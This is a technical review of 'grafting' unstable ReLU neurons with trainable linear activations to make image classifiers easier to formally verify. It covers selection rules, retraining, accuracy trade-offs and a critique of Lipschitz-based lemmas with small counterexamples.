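| Neuron | rᵤ | rₛ | Total at γ = 2 | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.35 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.95 |

At γ = 2 the rule ranks A first, which is very often unstable and moderately important. At γ = 1 it ranks B first, and at γ = 0 it ranks C first, which has little importance to the network. But C is rarely unstable, so grafting it helps the verifier little. Grafting C can still change the network's predictions, because a ReLU that is stable around each image may be active for some images and inactive for others, and no single line reproduces both behaviors.

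The best candidates have high rᵤ and low rₛ. When Chen and colleagues plotted the two scores and divided the neurons into four regions, a quarter of the neurons fell into the high-rᵤ, low-rₛ region. At a grafting ratio of 50%, at least half of the grafted neurons must therefore come from the other regions, and the weight γ determines which ones.

The choice of rule matters enormously for verification. These are the results for ConvBig, with half of the neurons grafted in every row but the first:

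| Selection rule | Unstable neuron ratio | Verified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grafting | 17.75% | 1.30% | 84.90% | 68.10% |
| Random | 12.23% | 3.90% | 79.33% | 60.92% |
| −rₛ (significance only) | 10.35% | 2.10% | 82.35% | 64.28% |
| rᵤ − rₛ | 6.39% | 14.50% | 77.88% | 59.91% |
| 2rᵤ − rₛ | 4.32% | 38.90% | 62.15% | 47.70% |
| rᵤ (instability only) | 4.13% | 38.70% | 59.39% | 45.77% |
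| γ·rᵤ − rₛ, γ falling from 2 to 0 | 4.32% | 39.12% | 62.23% | 47.73% |

Choosing only insignificant neurons preserves standard accuracy well but leaves the network about as hard to verify as before. Even random selection gives slightly higher verified accuracy.

The largest change comes between γ = 1 and γ = 2. Verified accuracy rises by 24.4 points and standard accuracy falls by 15.7, although the unstable neuron ratio drops by only about two points. Chen and colleagues report no results for fixed values of γ between 1 and 2, where a better compromise might lie.

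They credit the falling γ with the best verified accuracy, but it beats a fixed γ of 2 by only 0.22 points, or about two images out of 1,000. Standard accuracy differs by only 0.08 points. On this evidence, the simpler rule with γ fixed at 2, 2rᵤ − rₛ, does just as well as the schedule.

Choosing neurons by significance (rₛ, with the falling γ) as well as instability (rᵤ) raises standard accuracy by 2.8 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 over choosing by instability alone. It has almost no effect on verified accuracy, so nearly all of the gain in provability comes from rᵤ.

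A higher verified accuracy does not necessarily mean a more robust network. The true share of robust images lies roughly between 14.50% and 59.91% with rᵤ − rₛ, and between 39.12% and 47.73% with the falling γ. The rᵤ − rₛ network could well be the more robust of the two, even though the verifier can prove robustness for fewer of its images.

The random row also shows a side effect of grafting. Replacing a random half of ConvBig's ReLUs should halve its unstable neuron ratio, from 17.75% to about 8.9%, but after retraining the ratio was 12.23%. In the four other combinations of network and dataset with a measured baseline, the ratio also ended 10% to 36% above half its original value. The remaining ReLUs were evidently unstable more often than before. One possible cause is that the new lines pass on perturbations that inactive ReLUs used to block. Another is the retraining, which does not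 reward stability. A good selection rule has to outweigh this effect as well as find the neurons that were initially unstable.

### Replacing the activations

Each selected neuron gets the activation az + b in place of its ReLU, with its own a and b. In a convolutional network, a filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, but each position counts as a separate neuron. The same filter can therefore have a steep line at one position, a flat line at the next and a ReLU at a third.

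Grafting makes a network faster to verify but not faster to run. A binary mask marks the neurons whose activations have been replaced with lines, and applying this mask takes time. On ConvBig, training time per batch rose from 0.076 to 0.123 seconds.

Han and Kim start every line at a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0, and attribute these values to Chen and colleagues. In the original experiments, any starting slope from 0 to 0.5 and any intercept from −0.5 to 0.5 was safe, but results became sensitive to the slope between 0.5 and 0.8. These experiments measured only standard and robust accuracy, so they don't show which starting slope is best for verification.

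Training then makes the lines flatter. On ConvBig, the learned slopes centre on values between 0.1 and 0.3 and the intercepts on 0, so a typical grafted neuron passes on only 10% to 30% of any change in its input. This makes it fairly similar to a pruned neuron.

This may be why trainable lines gained only two points of verified accuracy over zeros on CNN-B. The selection rule mattered more on that network. Pruning half of the activations by gradient alone gave 42.50% verified accuracy, and including instability in the selection raised this by 5.9 points, even when every replacement was zero. It also lowered standard accuracy by 5.9 points, from 79.05% to 73.19%, and the trainable lines recovered 0.9 points of that loss.

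Training the slope a and intercept b might also add little in some layers because they reach the next layer only through the products wⱼaⱼ and wⱼbⱼ. In a fully connected layer, every outgoing weight wⱼ is free to change, so training can rescale the weights instead of the slope and adjust the next layer's constants instead of the intercept. As long as the slope is not zero, making it trainable therefore doesn't let the network represent any new functions. In convolutional layers, many positions share the same weights, so a separate line for each position does add flexibility.

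On ConvBig, most of the grafted neurons are in the first three activation layers and the last. The selection rule ranks all neurons together, so the grafts need not be spread evenly across layers. Early convolutional layers tend to have the most neurons, which probably accounts for part of the pattern. In the first layer the grafted neurons form blocks. Neighbouring neurons there respond to overlapping patches of the image, so they are likely to have similar bounds and scores.

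### Retraining

Right after the replacement, many neurons give outputs that the rest of the network was not trained on. Chen and colleagues correct this with 100 more epochs of the same adversarial training as before. The learning rate starts at 0.01 for the slopes and intercepts and 0.001 for the original weights, and gradually falls for both. This stage uses neither the verifier nor any computed bounds, so training takes much less computation than certified training. The method uses bounds to choose the neurons and to check the finished network.

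To see whether the old weights need to change at all, they also retrained ConvBig with only the lines free to move:

| Retraining | Unstable neuron ratio | Verified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines only | 5.24% | 36.20% | 57.60% | 44.33% |
| Lines and weights | 4.32% | 39.12% | 62.23% | 47.73% |

Adjusting the lines alone raises verified accuracy from 1.30% to 36.20%. Training the weights as well adds another 2.9 points, but it helps standard accuracy more, raising it by 4.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that retrained weights preserve more resistance to attacks, leaving more images that a verifier could prove robust. Consistent with this, robust accuracy rises by 3.4 points, about as much as verified accuracy.

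Chen and colleagues also tried grafting gradually, replacing a small portion of the neurons at a time over the first 100 epochs of training so that the network could adapt between steps. On CNN-B, this gave a standard accuracy of 75.43%, compared with 74.08% for grafting in one step, but verified accuracy was 49.00% instead of 50.40%. Robust accuracy was practically the same, and more neurons remained unstable (5.91% compared with 5.36%). Chen and colleagues used the one-step version for their main results.

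They also combined grafting with the three techniques that Xiao and colleagues had used to make networks easier to verify. These are the results on CNN-B:

| Training | Unstable neuron ratio | Verified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting alone | 5.36% | 50.40% | 74.08% |
| + ReLU stability loss | 5.71% | 51.90% | 75.95% |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 5.83% | 51.90% | 76.31% |
| + small-weight pruning | 5.88% | 52.50% | 76.29% |
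| + all three | 5.73% | 52.55% | 76.15% |

Each technique improves both accuracies by one to two points, although one usually improves at the expense of the other. Combining them adds almost nothing beyond small-weight pruning alone. The unstable neuron ratio is higher in every combination, even the one with the stability loss, which is meant to reduce it. Verified accuracy evidently depends on both the number of unstable neurons and the weights that multiply each neuron's relaxation error.

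### Grafting the toy network

The final step is to verify the network, for which Chen and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle a mix of ReLU and linear neurons. The search skips the grafted neurons and treats the remaining ReLUs as usual, so the verifier is still complete.

The toy network from earlier,

f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

has a minimum of 0.1, but without a split the verifier could prove only that f(x) ≥ −0.15. The shortfall came from the second neuron. Grafting that neuron with the usual starting values, a = 0.4 and b = 0, replaces ReLU(x + 0.5) with 0.4(x + 0.5). The new network is

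g(x) = 0.4 + 2·ReLU(x) − 0.4x.

For negative x, g falls as 0.4 − 0.4x, and for positive x it rises as 0.4 + 1.6x, so its minimum is 0.4. The first neuron is still unstable, and the verifier gives it the lower line αx:

g(x) ≥ 0.4 + (2α − 0.4)x.

Setting α = 0.2 removes the slope and gives a bound of 0.4, which is exactly the minimum. The proof takes no splits.

However, g is a different function from f:

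| x | Original f(x) | Grafted g(x) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The grafted neuron's input has limits of −0.5 and 1.5. At the upper limit, its ReLU would output 1.5, but the line outputs 0.6. The network subtracts this neuron's output, so g exceeds f by 0.9 at x = 1.

### Relaxation error and replacement error

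Grafting removes one kind of error and introduces another. Relaxation error, which was 0.25 in the toy network, is looseness in the verifier's bounds. It can make a verifier return "don't know" for a true property, but it can't produce a false proof, because the bounds are always conservative. Splitting neurons reduces this error without changing the network.

Replacement error is a change in the network's own output, up to 0.9 in the example. More computation can't reduce it, because even an exact verifier would be analysing the altered network. Depending on the weights, a graft may raise or lower the output, and may make a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct.

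Both errors can involve the same line. The verifier may use 0.4z as a lower bound on the output of an unstable ReLU, paired with an upper line to cover the other possible outputs. If grafting replaces the ReLU with 0.4z, the line becomes the neuron's actual output, and no other output is possible for a given z.

Lowering the toy network's constant from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the original network's minimum to −0.1, so the property f(x) > 0 becomes false. The grafted version's minimum is 0.2, so a verifier would easily prove the property for it. That proof would be correct for the grafted network, but it would be wrong to apply it to the original.

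Retraining does not close this gap, because it adjusts the weights and lines to classify attacked training images correctly, and the loss does not reward agreement with the old network. ConvBig's standard accuracy fell from 84.90% to 62.23%, so the old and retrained networks must assign different classes to at least 22.67% of the test images.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) makes the same objection, grouping grafting with other techniques that "do not verify the original neural network", and develops a method that leaves the network unchanged. The method uses neurons that become stable in part of the input region as the search narrows. The paper slightly misdescribes grafting, though, by stating that Chen and colleagues linearise stable neurons. Replacing a stable ReLU with the linear piece it already uses would not change the output in the region where it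 is stable. Grafting targets unstable neurons, whose two pieces no single line can match, so some replacement error is unavoidable.

This matters when someone needs a guarantee for an existing network, perhaps because users rely on its present behaviour. The problem goes away if the developer deploys the grafted network, because the proof then covers the network in use.

In principle, a second proof could extend the guarantee to the original network. Suppose the grafted network's output is at least m throughout the region, and a verifier also proves that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than d there. If d is smaller than m, the original's output must be positive too. Differential verification aims to prove such limits. *ReluDiff* (2020) describes a tool that takes two related networks, an input region and a permitted difference, and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".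 *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) considers a case closer to grafting, in which developers prune and perhaps retrain a validated network and then want to prove that the new version behaves equivalently.

The toy network shows how hard this condition is to meet. The line 0.4z gives an m of 0.4 but a d of 0.9. The line closest to the ReLU, 0.75z + 0.1875, lowers d to 0.1875 but also lowers m to 0.0375. Neither line meets the condition, even though the original property is true. Chen and colleagues do not attempt such a proof, and their verified accuracies apply only to the grafted networks.

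## How much more can be proved after grafting, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In 2022 Chen and colleagues tested grafting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a digit-recognition dataset of photographed house numbers. They used ConvBig on all three. On CIFAR-10 they also used CNN-B, ResNet-4B (an 11-layer residual network) and ConvHuge (a wide seven-layer network with 17.2 million parameters). Each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.1 on MNIST, about 25 brightness levels, and by up to 2/255 on the other two datasets. They measured verified accuracy (VA) on the first 1,000 test images, giving the verifier 300 seconds per image.

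### Grafting half of the neurons

These are the results before grafting and with half of the neurons grafted. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Network and dataset | Grafted | UNR | VA | SA | RA | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 0% | 31.27 | 0.10 | 99.29 | 97.14 | 262.11 |
| | 50% | 5.85 | 82.30 | 98.68 | 92.73 | 40.21 |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 0% | 10.78 | 16.70 | 89.71 | 75.74 | 218.49 |
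| | 50% | 3.11 | 57.80 | 78.75 | 63.90 | 16.68 |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 15.85 | 37.40 | 79.95 | 62.23 | 127.50 |
| | 50% | 5.36 | 50.40 | 74.08 | 58.76 | 39.32 |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 19.94 | 0.80 | 76.69 | 60.14 | 45.56 |
| | 50% | 6.03 | 38.10 | 60.13 | 46.12 | 42.83 |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17.75 | 1.30 | 84.90 | 68.10 | 121.61 |
| | 50% | 4.32 | 39.12 | 62.23 | 47.73 | 42.80 |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | 0% | out of memory | – | 90.68 | 73.57 | – |
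| | 50% | 4.41 | 28.30 | 62.62 | 49.37 | 155.78 |

Verified accuracy rose by between 13.0 and 82.2 points wherever there is a baseline. Standard accuracy (SA) and robust accuracy (RA) fell everywhere, with SA falling by 0.61 points on MNIST and by 28.1 points on ConvHuge. One entry, 39.12%, is slightly odd because it cannot be a share of exactly 1,000 images.

According to the 2022 paper's abstract, grafting brings improvements of over 30% on CIFAR-10 models. This is true of ResNet-4B and ConvBig, which gained 37.3 and 37.8 points, but CNN-B gained only 13.0. The gains were largest on networks for which the verifier could prove almost nothing before grafting.

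Grafting brought ResNet-4B and ConvBig to about the same verified accuracy that CNN-B, a smaller network, had before any grafting (37.40%). Their standard accuracy was then 18 to 20 points below the ungrafted CNN-B's 79.95%, so the ungrafted CNN-B would have been a better choice for someone who wanted a provably robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Grafting CNN-B raised its verified accuracy to 50.40%, the highest for CIFAR-10 in these experiments.

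### Pruning and random grafting

Chen and colleagues also pruned half of the activations with each of their three baseline methods (SAP, GAP and Hydra), and grafted a randomly chosen half. Their own selection rule gave the highest verified accuracy on every network, but its lead varied a lot. On MNIST it reached 82.30%, and the next best method, Hydra, reached 12.70%. On SVHN it reached 57.80%, and random grafting came second with 37.40%. On CIFAR-10 SAP always came second, with 21.70% on ResNet-4B, 25.80% on ConvBig and 47.30% on CNN-B.

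On ResNet-4B, grafting beat SAP on both provable robustness and standard accuracy, with standard accuracy 11 points higher. SAP had higher standard accuracy on the other two networks, by 2.9 points on ConvBig and 1.0 point on CNN-B. The choice on CNN-B is close because, out of 1,000 images, grafting proves robustness for 31 more than SAP but misclassifies about 10 more.

GAP usually preserved standard accuracy best. On SVHN, it raised verified accuracy from 16.70% to 26.20% and standard accuracy from 89.71% to 90.09%. Grafting verified more than twice as many images on that dataset, but lowered standard accuracy by 11 points.

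The comparison also shows that the unstable neuron ratio (UNR) can be a poor predictor of verified accuracy. On SVHN, Hydra left 5.04% of the neurons unstable and reached 26.60% verified accuracy, while grafting 30% of the network left 5.45% unstable and reached 56.80%. On MNIST, SAP reduced the ratio to 7.38% but reached only 4.20% verified accuracy, while 30% grafting left a ratio of 10.43% and reached 59.40%.

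The ratio counts every unstable neuron equally, but the small activations that SAP removes may well have loosened the bounds least.

### Grafting more or fewer neurons

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with 30% and 80% of the neurons grafted:

| Network and dataset | VA, 30% | VA, 50% | VA, 80% | SA, 30% | SA, 50% | SA, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 59.40 | 82.30 | 82.40 | 99.13 | 98.68 | 98.63 |
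| ConvBig, SVHN | 56.80 | 57.80 | 58.70 | 80.71 | 78.75 | 78.56 |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 49.00 | 50.40 | 44.40 | 77.10 | 74.08 | 61.20 |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 24.50 | 38.10 | 39.70 | 63.71 | 60.13 | 57.64 |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 27.30 | 39.12 | 41.00 | 71.97 | 62.23 | 55.20 |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 28.30 | 32.30 | 90.19 | 62.62 | 40.80 |

Raising the grafting ratio from 30% to 50% increases verified accuracy by 12 to 23 points on MNIST, ResNet-4B and ConvBig with CIFAR-10. On CNN-B, it increases verified accuracy by only 1.4 points and lowers standard accuracy by 3.0 points, so 30% looks like the better choice there.

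Chen and colleagues write that grafting beyond 50% starts to harm both generalisation and robustness, particularly on CIFAR-10, because it adds too much linearity. Standard accuracy falls on all four CIFAR-10 networks, by 2.5 to 21.8 points. Verified accuracy falls only on CNN-B, and still rises by up to 4.0 points on the other networks.

CNN-B is the exception because its robust accuracy fell too far, from 58.76% at 50% grafting to 48.34% at 80%. The verifier did prove a larger share of the images that were still robust, and the gap between RA and VA shrank from 8.4 points to 3.9. But at 50% grafting it had already proved robustness for 50.40% of the images, more than the 48.34% that withstood the attack at 80%.

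On MNIST and SVHN, raising the grafting ratio from 50% to 80% changed almost nothing. The extra ReLUs apparently did little to help those networks classify digits or resist attacks.

Accuracy depends more on which neurons are grafted than on how many. On SVHN, grafting a random half of ConvBig lowered standard accuracy by 2.3 points, while grafting 30% by the selection rule lowered it by 9.0. On ResNet-4B the losses were 7.1 and 13.0 points. Frequently unstable neurons seem to provide much of the network's useful non-linearity, which would explain why it is hard to make a network verifiable without losing accuracy.

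### Why two grafted networks took longer to verify

Most grafted networks took less time to verify, as expected with fewer unstable neurons. Chen and colleagues report reductions of 5.99% to 94.08% in the average time per image. But two networks took longer after 30% grafting. The average rose from 45.56 to 153.69 seconds for ResNet-4B and from 121.61 to 159.74 seconds for ConvBig on CIFAR-10.

This is because the verifier stopped early on some images with the original networks, where the bounds were so loose that further splitting was hopeless. Chen and colleagues plotted the average lower bound after branching and found that grafting half of the neurons shrank it by a factor of 5 to 744, depending on the network.

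The reported times fit this explanation. They cover only images that the network classified correctly even under attack. On the original ResNet-4B, the verifier found proofs for about 1% of these images. If it had searched for the full 300 seconds on the rest, the average would have been close to 300 seconds. The average was 45.56 seconds, so it used the full time on at most 15% of the images.

After 30% grafting, about half of the images that survived the attack still had no proof. If each of these took 300 seconds, they would add about 150 seconds to the average. The actual averages were 154 and 160 seconds, so the verifier now ran out of time on nearly every image it could not settle and settled the rest comparatively quickly.

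The average time is therefore a poor measure of speed, because it mostly reflects timeouts. Grafting half of ResNet-4B's neurons cut the average time per image by only 6%, from 45.56 to 42.83 seconds. But the verifier failed on nearly every image before grafting, and afterwards it proved robustness for most of the images that survived the attack.

Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off of 300 seconds and also tried 1,000. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness with its own benchmark, allows 60 seconds per image and also counts timeouts as failures. Chen and colleagues report that the verifier quickly proves many more images on the grafted networks than on the originals, so the grafted networks' advantage does not depend on a long time limit.

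### A network with 17 million parameters

Chen and colleagues used ConvHuge to test whether grafting works on large networks. They write that it is usually impractical to verify an adversarially trained network with more than 10 million parameters. The original ConvHuge had so many unstable neurons that α,β-CROWN could not load it into 48 GB of graphics memory. Grafting 30% of the neurons lowered standard accuracy by only 0.5 points, but the verifier still ran out of memory.

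With 50% of its neurons grafted, the network could be verified, and its verified accuracy was 28.30%, but standard accuracy had fallen from 90.68% to 62.62%. At 80%, verified accuracy rose to 32.30% and standard accuracy fell to 40.80%, so the network misclassified nearly three in five unperturbed images. Only 0.17% of the neurons were then unstable, and verification took an average of 4 seconds per image. Verified accuracy was close to the robust accuracy of 33.43%, so the verifier had settled almost every image.

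The paper reports the 32.30% at ε = 8/255 in its introduction but at 2/255 in its results table. The table is probably right, because the paper's table of results for 8/255 covers only CNN-B. If so, the result is weaker than the introduction suggests, since a proof for changes of up to two brightness levels is much easier than one for up to eight.

Grafting made complete verification possible for a network as large as ConvHuge, which was one of the paper's aims. But the original CNN-B had higher verified and standard accuracy than the grafted ConvHuge at either grafting ratio, so verifiability was not a reason to prefer the larger network. The 50% result also seems fragile, since Han and Kim got a verified accuracy of 9.40% when they re-ran the method on ConvHuge in 2025.

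### Is the trade-off better?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the grafted networks reach "a clearly better trade-off", especially ConvBig on MNIST and SVHN. They support this by comparing the gain in verified accuracy with the loss in standard accuracy. ConvBig on CIFAR-10 gained 37.8 points in verified accuracy and lost 22.7 points in standard accuracy.

These points are not interchangeable, because verified accuracy also depends on how easy the network is to analyse. Verified accuracy can therefore rise even if the network has become less robust.

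For ConvBig on CIFAR-10, the true share of robust images was between 1.30% (VA) and 68.10% (RA) before grafting, and between 39.12% and 47.73% afterwards. Grafting narrowed the range from about 67 points to 9, but the new range lies entirely inside the old one, so we can't tell from these figures whether robustness rose or fell. The same is true of the other four comparisons in the table.

Whether grafting made ConvBig less robust depends on where the original network's true robustness lay in the old range. If the original was robust on more than 47.73% of test images, grafting made it less robust. The original could have been at or below that figure only if the attack on it missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of all test images.

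Results on other networks suggest that such attacks rarely miss so many. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with a complete verifier on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. PGD caused errors on 4.10% of the test images. The verifier found errors on 4.21%, but left another 3% undecided.

Results from newer verifiers on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, a method that learns extra constraints from branches the search has already ruled out. On the adversarially trained network CNN-B-Adv-4, BICCOS reached a verified accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 56.0% for β-CROWN. The upper limit from attacks was 63.5%, so the attack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 1.5% of the test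 images.

These networks differ from ConvBig in size and training, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a miss of 20% is unlikely. Grafting probably lowered ConvBig's true robustness on CIFAR-10 by an unmeasured amount, while making the remaining robustness far easier to prove.

Chen and colleagues measured VA on 1,000 images and RA on the full test set, and accuracy on 1,000 images can easily be two or three points higher or lower than on the full set. Narrow gaps between VA and RA, such as the 1.1 points on ConvHuge at 80% grafting, could therefore be due to the choice of images. The 20-point fall in RA is not affected, because both measurements used the full set.

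Better verifiers can also raise verified accuracy without changing the network or its standard accuracy. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS proved robustness for 54.5% of the images, compared with 47.5% for β-CROWN. This 7-point gain is about half of what grafting achieved on Chen and colleagues' own CNN-B, so the low baselines of 2022 were partly due to the verifiers available then.

MNIST is the best case for grafting. Verified accuracy rose from 1 to 823 images in 1,000, while standard accuracy fell by only 0.61 points. Robustness may have suffered more than standard accuracy, since the network got 7.27% of images wrong under attack, up from 2.86%. Many users would accept the extra errors to get proofs on more than four-fifths of the images.

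The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 are harder to accept, but their size is uncertain. Grafting lowered standard accuracy by only 9.0 points in Han and Kim's re-run on ConvBig, so it is unclear how much of the 22.7-point loss comes from grafting itself and how much from the details of training.

### Corner cases

Overall accuracy can hide worse performance on a small subset of images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) showed this for weight pruning. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels. They called a test image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the most common prediction among networks at a given pruning level differed from the most common prediction among the unpruned networks.

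On CIFAR-10, between 114 and 216 of the 10,000 test images met this definition, depending on the level of pruning. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% to 51% of these images correctly, compared with about 95% of all images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to examine such images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images.

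Chen and colleagues used images of this kind as corner cases for CNN-B, with half of its neurons grafted:

| | VA, corner cases | SA, corner cases | VA, regular test set | SA, regular test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN-B | 9.01% | 54.05% | 37.40% | 79.95% |
| Grafted CNN-B | 20.72% | 51.35% | 50.40% | 74.08% |

Verified accuracy rose by 11.7 points on the corner cases, nearly as much as on the regular images, and standard accuracy fell by less. The gain in verified accuracy from grafting therefore does not seem to be limited to easy images.

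The test is small, however. The paper does not give the number of corner cases, but all four percentages are consistent with a set of 111 images. If so, grafting raised the number of images the verifier proved robust from 10 to 23 and lowered the number the network classified correctly from 60 to 57. The rise in verified accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The three-image drop in standard accuracy could easily be chance.

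Another problem is that Hooker and colleagues' method finds the images most sensitive to the removal of weights, and grafting may affect different ones. Grafting also lowers overall accuracy much more than pruning does. Even with 90% of the weights pruned, Hooker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost only 0.4 points, compared with 5.9 for the grafted CNN-B and 22.7 for the grafted ConvBig. Losses that large could be concentrated in one or two of the ten classes, but Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy by class. A more direct test would apply the same method to grafting, by training several grafted and several ungrafted networks and examining the images on which the two groups' most common predictions differ.

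## Why should replacing an activation with a line tighten the bounds?

Chen and colleagues explain the gains from grafting in terms of the number of unstable neurons, and support this with experiments but no theorem. Han and Kim set out to supply the theory in 2025, but they argue that grafting helps mainly because a straight line needs no relaxation, so each graft removes one neuron's relaxation error.

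This changes which neurons are worth grafting first, because the error depends on the width of a neuron's bounds and the size of its outgoing weights. Han and Kim use the local Lipschitz constant to measure the combined effect of these errors, and they state two lemmas and a theorem about it. The small examples that test those claims below do not come from their paper.

### The local Lipschitz constant

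The local Lipschitz constant L of a function f around an image x₀ is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖∞

over all pairs of different inputs within ε of x₀. A small constant can prove robustness. No permitted change can lower f by more than Lε, so the correct class keeps its lead over the rival whenever f(x₀) > Lε.

For a smooth function, L is the steepest slope in the region, where the slope at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. A ReLU network has no derivative at its bends, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that the rule still holds if each bend is given the slopes of the pieces around it and every slope in between. With a single input, L is therefore the slope of the steepest piece.

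L is hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate, because the possible error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their exact method uses mixed-integer programming and works only on tiny networks. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran it on networks with 16 inputs and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. It found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer, but ran out of time with 64.

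For larger networks, researchers compute an upper bound on L. Shi and colleagues start from the pre-activation bounds. A stable ReLU has a derivative of 0 or 1 throughout the region, while an unstable one can have either, so they allow any value from 0 to 1. They then bound the slope of the whole network by passing linear bounds through the chain rule.

The computed constant depends heavily on the method. On the same three-layer MNIST network, the average bound was 688 without branching and 397 with it. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, one method gave about 18,600, while the crude method of multiplying the layers' norms gave about 1.7 million. A fall in the computed constant may therefore mean that a network has become less sensitive, or only that it has become easier to analyse.

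### Lemma 1: a single neuron

Lemma 1 concerns one unstable ReLU. After relaxation, its output may be anything between the verifier's lower and upper lines. A grafted neuron has no such slack, so its output can vary only because z varies. The lemma's conclusion is that grafting narrows the interval of outputs that the verifier has to allow for. With the lower line αz, this amounts to

|a|(u − l) ≤ u − αl.

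The left side is the span of the grafted line. The right side is the distance from the lowest point of the verifier's lower line to the highest point of its upper line.

If l = −1, u = 1 and α = 0.5, the upper line reaches 1 and the lower line falls to −0.5, so the relaxed output spans 1.5. A line with slope 0.4 runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and spans 0.8, so the inequality holds.

However, the true output of the ReLU runs from 0 to 1, a span of 1, so only 0.5 of the total reduction of 0.7 comes from removing relaxation error. The other 0.2 comes from replacing the ReLU with a flatter function, which changes the network. This second effect grows as the line gets flatter. A slope of 0.2, typical of the trained lines on ConvBig, would reduce the span by 1.1 in this example, and more than half of that would come from flattening. Removing relaxation error therefore only partly explains why grafted neurons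 have narrow intervals.

The inequality also depends on the slope. Han and Kim assume a slope of at most 1, but in the same example a slope of 0.8 gives a span of 1.6, which is wider than the relaxed output. The inequality fails by much more when the neuron's input range is lopsided. With l = −5 and u = 0.1, the ReLU never outputs more than 0.1, so a verifier that uses zero as the lower line gives a span of 0.1, while a line with slope 0.4 gives a span of 2.04.

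### Lemma 2: the whole network

Han and Kim then extend the claim from one neuron to the network. Lemma 2 (numbered Lemma 1 in the paper's first version) concerns a network f in which grafting replaces the unstable ReLUs of a layer with lines of slope at most 1. Its conclusion is

L(f_graft) ≤ L(f),

where both constants refer to the same image and the same ε.

The proof in the first version goes through the network layer by layer. In place of the Lipschitz constant, it uses the width of a neuron's computed bounds divided by 2ε. Each pixel has a range of width 2ε, so this ratio starts at 1 in both the original and grafted networks. The width for a neuron in the next layer is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight. Grafting multiplies some terms of the sum by a slope of at most 1, so the sum cannot grow. Han and Kim conclude that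 if the widths in one layer are no larger than before grafting, the same is true in the next layer, and so on up to the output.

The ratio differs from the Lipschitz constant L because it depends on the highest and lowest values of the output over the whole region, while L depends on the steepest slope anywhere in it. A function that rises steeply and falls back has a large L but a small range. The ratio cannot exceed L if the range is exact, but it can if the bounds are loose. A narrower computed range therefore does not imply a smaller L.

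A network with two ReLUs shows that the lemma is false for the exact constant. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

For positive x only the first neuron is active, and for negative x only the second. In both cases f(x) = x, so L = 1. Both neurons are unstable. Grafting the second one with slope 0.4 replaces ReLU(−x) with −0.4x and gives

f_graft(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.4x.

This function has a slope of 0.4 for negative x and 1.4 for positive x, so L has risen to 1.4. In the original network, only one of the two neurons was active at a time. The grafted neuron is always active, so its slope adds to that of the other neuron when x is positive.

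Jordan and Dimakis use a similar pair of neurons to write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They point out that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, computes the derivative of this expression at zero as 2 instead of 1, because the chain rule treats the two neurons separately and doesn't account for how they cancel.

The toy network from the earlier sections, f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), is another counterexample. Its pieces have slopes of 0, −1 and 1, so L = 1. Grafting its second neuron with the line 0.4z changes the slopes to −0.4 and 1.6, so L rises to 1.6. The table compares three quantities for the original and grafted networks. The derivative-based bound is calculated by letting each unstable ReLU have any derivative from 0 to 1, as Shi and colleagues do. The computed range comes from a verifier that chooses the best lower lines.

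| | Two-ReLU example, original | Two-ReLU example, grafted | Toy network, original | Toy network, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant L | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Derivative-based upper bound on L | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Width of computed range ÷ 2ε | 1 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.8 |

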